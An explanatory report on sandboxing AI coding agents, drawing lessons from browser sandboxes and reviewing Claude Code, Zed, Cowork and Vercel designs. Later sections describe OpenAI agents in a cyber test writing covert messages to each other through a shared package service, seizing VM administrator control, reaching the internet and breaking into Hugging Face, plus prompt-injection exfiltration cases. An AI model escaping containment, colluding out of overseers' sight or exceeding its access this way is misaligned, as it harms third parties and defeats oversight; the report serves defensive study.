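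Mozilla later cut page processes off from Win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that handles windows and much of the graphics. Mozilla says this was possible only after about four years of redesigning Firefox's internal boundaries. A separate graphics process still needs access to the hardware, so moving graphics work there protects the computer only if a hijacked page process can't easily take over the graphics process.

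### The messages a renderer can send

As renderers lost direct access to the system, the messages they could send to the broker became more valuable to attackers. Mozilla's developers warned that even a strong sandbox is useless if the messaging code or the trust model behind it is weak. Developers have to design the broker on the assumption that a renderer may send false requests.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Mojo, Chrome's messaging system, in March 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) describes it as an incorrect handle on Windows that allowed a sandbox escape. Windows uses handles for many system objects besides files, so passing the wrong one can grant access that the sandbox was supposed to block. TechNadu's *Complex APT Campaign Exploits Google Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability, Fix Available* attributes the flaw to a logical error where Chrome's sandbox interacts with Windows.

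The security company Kaspersky discovered the attacks. The attackers sent media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia emails that looked like invitations to a forum called the Primakov Readings. Opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect the computer. The attack chained two exploits. The first, which Kaspersky never obtained, gave the attackers control of a renderer, and the second escaped the sandbox. The sandbox therefore forced the attackers to find two flaws, but that didn't stop a well-resourced group.

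Google released a fix in Chrome 134.0.6998.177 on 25 March, within about two weeks of the first infections Kaspersky detected. Rapid7's *MFSA2025-19 Firefox* (2025) lists a related Firefox fix dated 27 March.

### Flaws found with AI in 2026

Mozilla began using AI models to search Firefox for security flaws in early 2026. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in two weeks. PPC Land reports that Mozilla's engineers began the next project with small experiments, asking Claude Mythos Preview to look for sandbox escapes. The model later found 271 flaws, some up to 20 years old, that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

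Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, up from a then-record 76 in March, according to The Decoder. Besides the 271 found by Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 111 internally, about a third of them also with the model. Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 of the 423, or nearly three quarters. Only some of the 423 were sandbox escapes. The official advisory for Firefox 150 has just 41 entries, but some combine many bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

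Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* describes the model's repeated attempts to escape the sandbox by a method that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to rule out that method, and every attempt failed. These failures are evidence that a design change removing a whole class of flaws can hold up against a model that finds hundreds of individual bugs.

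Google also uses its Gemini AI models to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome, as its *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes. A Chrome 155 update in October fixed 247 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome 155 Update Patches 247 Vulnerabilities*). In November, an update to Chrome 158 fixed another 204, six of them critical. AI had helped to find two of the six, according to Arntz (2026) in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*. Within a week, and after eighteen years of work on Chrome's sandbox, Google was distributing a fix for another critical flaw, a sandbox escape covered in Windows Forum's *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401 Sandbox Escape* (2026).

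### What browser makers had that agent developers may lack

A renderer takes in a page and produces an image, so it needs little access outside its own memory, and a few broad rules cover most of that access. A coding agent may need to install packages, run unfamiliar programs and change files all over a project, which makes it more like Chromium's plug-ins than its renderers. Chromium's developers left plug-ins outside the sandbox because they could not predict what a plug-in would need, and the problem eased only when the web stopped using them. Agent developers are unlikely to see demand for shell access disappear in the same way.

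Browser makers also controlled both ends of the broker's interface. When Google decided that the broker should stop trusting renderers about which site they represented, it could change the renderer and the broker together and test the result on some users before releasing it to everyone. An agent's shell commands, by contrast, can run thousands of existing programs, none of which were written to request permission through a broker. An agent's developer can define a narrow interface for a few tools, but every new tool or server that a user connects adds requests the interface's designer didn't plan for.

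Chromium's upload rule worked because the user chose each file just before the browser used it. People use agents largely to avoid making such choices. If a user approves a whole folder at the start, the agent may later read files the user never thought about.

Google pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) has a space for the reward beside each browser flaw, although the amounts were still undecided. Several of the flaws are dated 27 October, and the fixes came out about three weeks later, on 18 November. Companies that sell sandboxes for agents can also offer rewards, and Vercel moved toward this with a security challenge for its small VMs.

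Browsers' fast updates are harder for agent sandboxes to copy. Google can send a corrected renderer and broker to most users in one release, though they have to restart the browser. An agent's sandbox may depend on a Linux kernel, a container runtime and VM software from different organizations, each with its own release schedule. As a result, Ubuntu's users still lacked an existing Linux fix when DepthFirst published its container escape.

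## What can a coding agent still affect from inside its sandbox?

A coding agent works on its owner's files, so its sandbox has to let it make some changes to them. Editors, build tools and version-control programs on the same computer often treat a project's contents as instructions. In 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that an agent could follow its sandbox's rules and still affect the rest of the computer through these programs.

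### Three places to run Claude's code

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes how the company confines its Claude models in three products.

On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Each session has its own filesystem, which disappears afterwards, and no code runs on the user's computer. Claude can therefore do little damage, but it also can't work on the user's own files. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers here and keep customers isolated from each other.

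Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most of the requests were presumably harmless, but approval prompts give little protection if users have stopped reading them.

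Anthropic therefore added a sandbox that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap, a tool built on namespaces, on Linux. Commands inside it can read files and write in the workspace, but have no network access by default. Because the boundary limits the damage, Claude can run most commands without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%.

Claude Cowork does general office work, often for people who can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic gave it a full VM on the user's computer and shared a folder chosen by the user with the VM. At first the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, also ran inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need to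 connect to databases and other programs there.

Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakens security only slightly, because the VM still confines the code that Claude runs. A drawback of the VM is that the security software companies run on employees' computers can't inspect it, and administrators have to collect Cowork's logs afterwards.

### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the disk, unlike the specification for command-line agents described above. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described the default as read access to the entire computer, except for certain denied directories. Broad read access saves users from listing every compiler, library and settings file that a build needs. But keeping their other files secret then depends on the network rules, and data can leave even through an approved domain.

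In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tested what an agent would do with such access. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for instructions the user didn't give were no help, because the user had given this one. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of reach. The sandbox's default settings rely on blocking the request.

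The defaults have changed little since May. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a command needs a new network domain, except in auto mode, where a second model reviews the request. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide from the software company makandra, calls the default configuration fairly relaxed and says that sandboxed commands can read everything in the home directory.

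Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it runs only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would refuse to run them. Anthropic offers a setting that makes it refuse, and suggests it for organizations that require sandboxing.

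A version of Claude Code released on 20 July 2026 added a setting that turns off file restrictions but keeps network restrictions, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates* (2026). This suits a user who cares only about where commands connect. Anthropic warns that a command could then change a program or settings file that later commands use, and so widen its own access on the next run.

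Even with every restriction on, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox settings block shell commands from reading a folder, Claude's file-reading tool can still read it unless a permission rule also forbids that. Local tool servers and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

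Some programs don't work in a sandbox, so when a command fails there, Claude can also ask to run it again outside. Usually the user decides, but in auto mode the second model does. Anthropic reports that this model misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted. If the user has already written a rule that allows the command, Claude can retry it without asking. Users can turn these retries off.

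Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, made somewhat different choices. It turned sandboxing on for everyone in version 1.14, and its sandbox also covers the agent's tool for fetching web pages. The comparison below is based on the two companies' own descriptions.

| | Claude Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands | Terminal and fetch tools |
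| Where commands can write | Working directory, temporary directory, added folders | Project folders, except Git's own data |
| Network | Needs approval for each new domain | Closed until the user grants access |
| What runs outside | File and web tools, hooks, local tool servers | Editing tool, language servers, tool servers, the user's own terminal |
| How the agent gets more access | A retry outside the sandbox | A request for particular privileges, with a reason |

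Zed's agent can't ask for write access to Git's data at all, because it could then add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

### Project files that other programs run

Language servers appear in the last column because they read a project to provide features such as error checking, and some run parts of the project to do so. In Zed's example, a project in the programming language Rust can include code that helps generate other code, and the usual Rust language server builds and runs it in the background. If the agent adds such code with the editing tool, that code runs outside the sandbox without further action from the agent, and perhaps without any from the user.

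This is the main gap in sandboxes for coding agents. Write T for the set of programs outside the sandbox that run code from files in the workspace W, and writes(h) for everything that program h may change. The agent can write directly only in W, but the changes it can bring about extend to

W ∪ ⋃ writes(h), taken over all h in T.

If even one program in T runs with the user's ordinary permissions, that set includes every file the user can change. The same goes for reading files and using the network. T is hard to list because it depends on the editor extensions and build tools each user has installed, few of which the sandbox's maker controls.

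The build file and Git hook in the earlier example of a tidied repository worked this way, but they took effect only when the user built the project or committed a change. Editors now automate many such steps. When a user opens a folder, an editor may look for a suitable version of Python, check the repository's status and load a list of tasks. For decades, people wrote the files that control these steps and colleagues could review them, so developers had little reason to design programs that treated the files as untrusted.

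### Seven findings in four products

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings from the security company Pillar Security's tests of four products: Cursor, an AI code editor; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent; Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent; and Antigravity, Google's code editor. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

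| Product | How the effect got out | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension ran an interpreter the agent had modified | Fixed |
| Cursor | The Git extension ran a helper chosen by Git data that the sandbox's rules had missed | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a hook file in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file the agent had written | Google rated it difficult to exploit |
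| Antigravity | The sandbox left macOS features open that could run code outside it | Google rated it difficult to exploit |
| Codex | A Git command on the "safe" list had side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A privileged local service did work for the agent | Fixed |

Cohen and colleagues sort the causes into four failure modes. Four of the seven findings (the first four rows of the table) come from workspace configuration that is really code.

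The Git case in Cursor also shows that a rule about names can miss what it is meant to protect. Git normally keeps its data in a folder called `.git`, and Cursor's sandbox protected that path. But Git lets a project use a folder with another name, which the rule didn't cover. Janus's file checks, which also approved names, had a similar weakness.

The second failure mode is a sandbox that allows everything except a list of forbidden operations, an approach Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. Antigravity's macOS rules worked this way.

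A list of permissions can also fail if its entries are too broad. Codex assumed from their names that certain commands only displayed information, so it ran them without asking. One was a Git command that normally shows a past change, but with other options or settings it could write files or start other programs. The list didn't account for those options. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a reward for it as a high-severity bug. Zed's developers argue that rules about command text can't stop a determined attacker, since a forbidden command can run under another name or inside a script.

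The last failure mode involves services such as Docker's, which need some explanation of their own.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a malicious repository. It did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin.

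Google's phrase "difficult to exploit" seems fair for an attack on one chosen person, but less so for an attack on whoever happens to open the repository. The attacks start with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model may ignore them. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 only about 0.1% of the time, though the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Those figures are for a different company's model and are not direct evidence about Antigravity. But an attacker can put the same file in front of thousands of developers, and programmers routinely trust strangers' code. Anthropic describes the typical Claude Code user as someone who installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

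Pillar sells a product that monitors the point where a program on the host picks up a file that an agent wrote, so it gains if buyers decide that the agent's own sandbox is not enough. This is little reason to doubt the individual flaws, most of which the makers fixed, but Pillar's general claims, such as its prediction of "thousands more to come", call for more caution. Seven findings in four products that the researchers chose can't establish how common the problem is.

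### Local services as a second place to work

A sandbox on Linux or macOS restricts a process and any processes it starts, but not a database or container manager that was already running. Such a service carries out the agent's requests outside the sandbox with the service's own permissions, as the database server does in the overlay example.

Whether this matters depends on what the service will do for its callers. A spelling checker adds little. Docker's service, as described earlier, can start a new container with access to the host's files, so an agent that can reach it can run programs in that container with fewer restrictions. The finding that affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI was of this kind. Cohen and colleagues list package managers, cloud tools, build services and device emulators as other programs on developers' machines that an agent could use in the same way.

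Before Pillar published, Anthropic had warned in Claude Code's documentation that allowing access to Docker's socket would effectively give a sandboxed command access to the host. On Linux, though, the sandbox's filter for blocking local sockets is optional, and users may have to install it separately.

On Windows, Microsoft's Linux subsystem lets a Linux program start a Windows program by sending Windows a request through a local socket, and the Windows program then runs outside the Linux sandbox. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation said the sandbox blocked this. The current version says the sandbox does so only if the optional filter is installed and the user hasn't allowed local sockets.

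Developers often use Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so they have a reason to run it outside. Anthropic's earlier documentation suggested exempting all Docker commands from the sandbox, but Anthropic now cautions that this exemption covers everything Docker can do. Docker also takes instructions from files in the project, so Claude could write one of those files and then run Docker on it outside the sandbox. A narrower exemption gives Claude fewer ways to do this.

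### Settings read too early and paths that change

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had answered. In the simplest one, a developer downloads a repository to review someone's proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, so it ran the hook before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. The attack did not involve the model, so a sandbox around the model's commands would not have stopped it.

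The other two cases were similar. All three involved a weakness at start-up, as runc's 2025 flaws did, and Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

Waiting for the user to trust a project before applying its settings leaves open what those settings should be able to do. In Claude Code, a trusted repository's settings could allow retries outside the sandbox even if the user had forbidden them, until version 2.1.285 gave the user's refusal priority. Anthropic was stricter with the newer setting that turns off file restrictions. Claude Code ignores that setting if it comes from a project.

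A user approves a folder as it is that day, but the agent may then spend weeks changing it, which raises the question of how long that trust should last. Anthropic expects more trouble from files that an agent reloads at the start of each session, such as its stored notes and instructions. If an attacker's text gets into one of these files, the agent will load it again every session.

Zed describes a much shorter gap. Suppose an agent can write in a project folder and asks for write access to a folder inside it. The user has little reason to refuse, since the agent can already write there. After the user approves, Zed passes the folder's path to Bubblewrap, which makes the folder available in a new sandbox. Before Bubblewrap does this, another process working for the same agent could replace the folder with a link to the user's home directory. Without a further check, the new sandbox would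 then get write access to the home directory, which the user never approved. In general, an agent could use this gap to turn read access to a directory into write access.

The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and blocks the command, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start.

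### A shared mount wider than the chosen folder

Cowork's VM should have been the strongest of the three designs for a user's own computer. Anthropic wrote in May that the VM mounted the user's chosen workspace and a folder of Claude settings, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Passwords and keys stayed in the host's secure store.

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork for the Mac. The Next Web reported that Cowork's VM had a writable mount of the host's whole filesystem. Only the administrator inside the VM was supposed to be able to use it. The researchers used the pedit COW flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to become that administrator. The agent could then read and change anything the Mac's logged-in user could, including access keys, and no permission request appeared. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI said the team had connected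 one folder and sent one short message.

Both accounts may be accurate for an ordinary program in the VM, which would have found only the connected folders. Anthropic was describing Cowork's first version, and the mount may have changed later. But if the researchers are right about the mount, the limit to the chosen folder depended on the guest's kernel. The hypervisor could not enforce it because it was configured to share the whole filesystem. Anthropic's account distinguishes two Cowork protections enforced outside the guest's kernel from four enforced inside it, which would fail if an attacker became administrator in the guest. On this evidence, the folder limit belonged in the second group.

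Updating the kernel would close the researchers' route to administrator access, but the mount would still expose as much of the host as before. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* quotes Accomplish AI's recommendation to share only the connected folders, or at least make the wider mount read-only. If only those folders were shared, even an administrator in the VM could reach little else on the host through the mount.

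The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had run Cowork locally and could have been attacked. SOCRadar, a security company, found no confirmed attacks using SharedRoot, and the public evidence was a successful test on the researchers' own Mac.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative", according to The Next Web, and issued no direct fix. It treated the researchers' recommendations as extra layers of defence. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem, but people who kept running it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the configuration themselves.

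Earlier that month, the security company Armadin had published a different attack on Cowork for Windows, which also gained administrator access inside the VM and removed its network restrictions. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not consider it a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That reasoning is reasonable for Armadin's attack, since such an attacker could usually read the user's files without Cowork. It would not apply to SharedRoot, which started inside the VM.

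Most individual subscribers can no longer choose the local version. For a while they could switch between the local and cloud versions in Cowork's settings, but since 6 October 2026 new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks already started on a user's computer can finish there. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* adds that local execution remains available for existing desktop installations, and on the Team and Enterprise plans this can still include new tasks.

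A cloud session runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, much like code on claude.ai. When Claude needs a file from the user's computer, it requests the file through the Claude desktop app. The app must be open, it serves only the folders the user has connected, and it checks each request against the user's permissions. An attacker who took over the cloud sandbox would not find the user's disk mounted there. But Anthropic's servers process any local file that Claude opens, which some users presumably chose the local version to avoid.

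Cowork can still write to connected folders, because people want the finished work on their own computers. The user's own tools may therefore run a build script that Claude edited in the cloud.

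## Does a list of permitted network destinations contain an agent?

Claude Code's sandbox relies on network rules to keep most of the user's files secret. Such rules usually include an egress allowlist, a list of the network destinations a sandboxed program may contact. In three cases made public in 2026, data or agents got past the network limits through an allowed destination. In one case, OpenAI's models ended up inside another company's servers.

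### File isolation with an open network

An agent that works on a private copy of a project in a small VM with open internet access can't damage the original files, but it can send their contents to any server. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues that such a sandbox contains the program but not the consequences of its actions. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, which builds a firewall into its sandboxes, but the argument holds for any product.

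Unrestricted network access also endangers systems beyond the host. A program could scan a company's internal network, or use credentials it finds in the sandbox to call other services and change data there. File isolation doesn't prevent this because it protects only the integrity of the host's files.

Closing the network completely would solve this, but many agents need to download a repository, install a package or call an AI model. Vercel's documentation page *Sandbox firewall* describes three settings. The default allows all traffic. The strictest blocks everything, including the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. The middle setting allows only the destinations the user lists. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar list for its own sandboxes, which block all other destinations once a developer has set it.

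An empty list should mean no access, and Vercel treats it that way. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the open-source software behind Claude Code's sandbox had a bug that left network limits unenforced if the policy listed no permitted domains. A user who asked for the strictest setting could therefore have got an open network. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

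### What an allowlist checks

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a website, it normally begins by sending the site's name unencrypted. Vercel's firewall checks that name against the list and passes allowed connections through without decrypting them. The firewall runs on the host, outside the VM, so code in the sandbox can't switch it off.

A firewall that works this way can't detect whether the program is downloading or uploading, which account it is using, or what the data contains. It also can't verify which website will answer, because many sites share the same servers and the encrypted request may name a different site from the one the firewall checked. Vercel notes that many providers reject these mismatches but that its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. It advises users to list narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else, or to have the firewall rewrite the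 name inside each request.

Some traffic carries no site name, so the user has to allow it by numerical address. Rules about names don't narrow a range of permitted addresses. If a policy lists only addresses, Vercel leaves name lookups unrestricted, and a program can use those lookups to send data out.

If the user asks, the firewall can decrypt traffic to particular sites and apply rules to each request. It blocks any site the user hasn't listed, but within a permitted site it allows any request that matches no rule, unless the user adds a final rule to reject the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default therefore applies to the choice of site but not, without that final rule, to the requests the program makes there.

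Decrypting traffic still doesn't reveal why a request was made. Uploading a report can look the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it.

### Files that left through Anthropic's own service

Claude Cowork's VM had an egress allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic describes an attack, reported by outsiders, that used this entry. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because its destination was on the list.

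An allowlist could have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, as long as the attacker's address wasn't on it. In the Cowork case, nothing about the destination was suspicious.

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at the address. Let F be the set of functions at a permitted address and A the set of accounts there. By checking only the address, the proxy allowed every combination in

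F × A,

including "upload a file" with "the attacker's account". Cowork needed some of those functions, but it needed only one account.

The fix was a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. If a is the account behind that token, the permitted set shrinks to

F × {a}.

The new proxy also reduces F by blocking request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Claude can still upload a file, but only to the account of the user it is working for.

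Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. Only the VM can identify the session's token. The disadvantage is that a check inside the VM depends on the VM's own kernel, whereas Vercel's firewall doesn't.

Anthropic had written the failed component itself. The company contrasts it with the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor it also used, which it had found dependable and which far more people have attacked and repaired. Anthropic also warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

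### An approved server that passes data on

Even if a permitted server receives only what it should, an allowlist can't control what that server does next. On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involves digital certificates, which computers use to verify each other's identity. When an approved server checked a certificate, it could be led to contact a server that was not on the list and pass information to it. The sandbox's firewall couldn't block this because the sandbox itself never communicated with the second server.

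Niv Hoffman, one of AIR's founders, said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, though it couldn't rule this out. The danger to a user depends on whether a server on their list behaves this way.

The user of an allowlist can't confine somebody else's server, so under Lampson's rule the server would have to be trusted. Write D for the listed destinations and relay(d) for the places that destination d can be made to contact on the program's behalf. The program's reach is then at least

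D ∪ ⋃ relay(d), taken over all d in D.

The user chooses D. The people who run each server determine relay(d), usually without knowing that anyone's sandbox depends on it.

### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a relay that OpenAI itself ran. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests of this kind. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The agents had no direct connection to the internet.

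They did need to install software packages (bundles of ready-made code), so OpenAI let them contact Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. In the notation above, Artifactory was in D, and its relay set was supposed to contain little more than those registries.

OpenAI wanted the agents to download packages, but the shared credentials it had given them also let them write files to the service. An agent could leave a note there, and an agent in a different run could read it. The agents were using permissions they had, so this required no security flaw.

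METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that OpenAI meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. But the agents shared one copy of Artifactory, which METR understood was not designed to stop its users from communicating. Artifactory stored the packages that agents requested, so a download by one agent also wrote to a store that the others could read. Agents could therefore see which packages others were installing even before any of them began leaving messages on purpose. This arrangement closely fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mechanisms shared by many users.

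### Warnings before the restart

Agents had been misusing the package service for months, in training runs as well as tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the service to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
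| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning of the research network |
| 4 July | The service fails under the agents' heavy use |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The staff who investigated the scanning on 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two groups within the company had seen the message board by July, but the people who led the response that month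 did not know about it or did not grasp its significance.

In July, OpenAI therefore treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with known flaws and reported one flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages. But the new service still had internet access for downloads, and agents in separate runs still shared it.

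Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service. By that afternoon, agents had a message board again. OpenAI had stopped them from writing files as before but had not closed the other ways of writing to the service, so they put their messages in the names of directories, which the service let them create without logging in. METR found that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to do this.

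### What happened on 9 July

On 9 July, an agent gained full administrator control of the VM that surrounded its sandbox. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same, so the isolation between its code and its VM had failed completely. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it.

The network controls still held after the first layer had failed, so they evidently didn't depend on anything the agent could change in the VM. But they had an exception for the package service, because nobody could have installed packages without one. The agent exploited flaws in that service, which then sent requests to the internet on the agent's behalf.

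At the network level, the agent had contacted only a permitted destination. The failure was in Artifactory, which should have fetched only packages from the intended registries. That made Artifactory part of the security boundary, although JFrog sells it for storing and distributing software. A large commercial package manager was unlikely to meet Anderson's requirement that such a component be small enough to test completely.

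Control of the VM gave the second agent no network access that other agents didn't already have. Those agents had reached the internet through the package service the day before, ahead of the first known takeover of a VM. A stronger VM would have kept the two agents inside their sandboxes on 9 July, but agents could still have reached the internet through the package service.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a somewhat different account, in which the models exploited the package service and then moved through the research network until they found a machine with internet access. According to the August report, which is based on a longer investigation, the package service was the main way out. The report is still largely OpenAI's own account. The company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR's investigation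 did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

### The effect on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions or other useful material. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, already exposed in a public dataset. It posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could get them.

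Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI, they:

- ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for the live service
- gained administrator control of at least one production machine, and equivalent access to a connected cluster
- obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data
- downloaded four private code repositories.

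Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. The high failure rate gave little protection because the agents could keep trying for days.

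The agents also used four accounts on four other services. One was on Modal, a cloud company, where a customer had left an application open to anyone. Agents took over the application and used it as a relay, although Modal's own platform remained secure. Once the agents were on the internet, they no longer had to send everything through OpenAI's package service, so closing that exception would not by itself have ended the attack.

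### Detection and repairs

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and did not realize that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and announced its involvement the next day.

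The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the store where OpenAI kept keys and passwords for its research systems. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster and used stolen credentials to set up public entry points, which may have exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet. By then the agents could alter the network boundary as well as get around it.

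OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research environment and removed Artifactory from it. Its longer-term plan deals with indirect routes as well as direct ones:

- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. They may use only a cached internet service, for particular tasks that need it.
- Two independent sets of controls limit the network, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster around it.
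- Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

High-risk code must also run in VM-based sandboxes, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the boundaries regularly. The first and last items in the list most directly address what went wrong on 9 July, because they apply to relay(d) as well as D.

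OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. It calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgment after studying the agents' behaviour closely. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

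## What happens when some of an agent's actions are simulated and others are real?

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records. It found that Claude models had entered real organizations' systems without having to bypass any network controls. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a connection was open.

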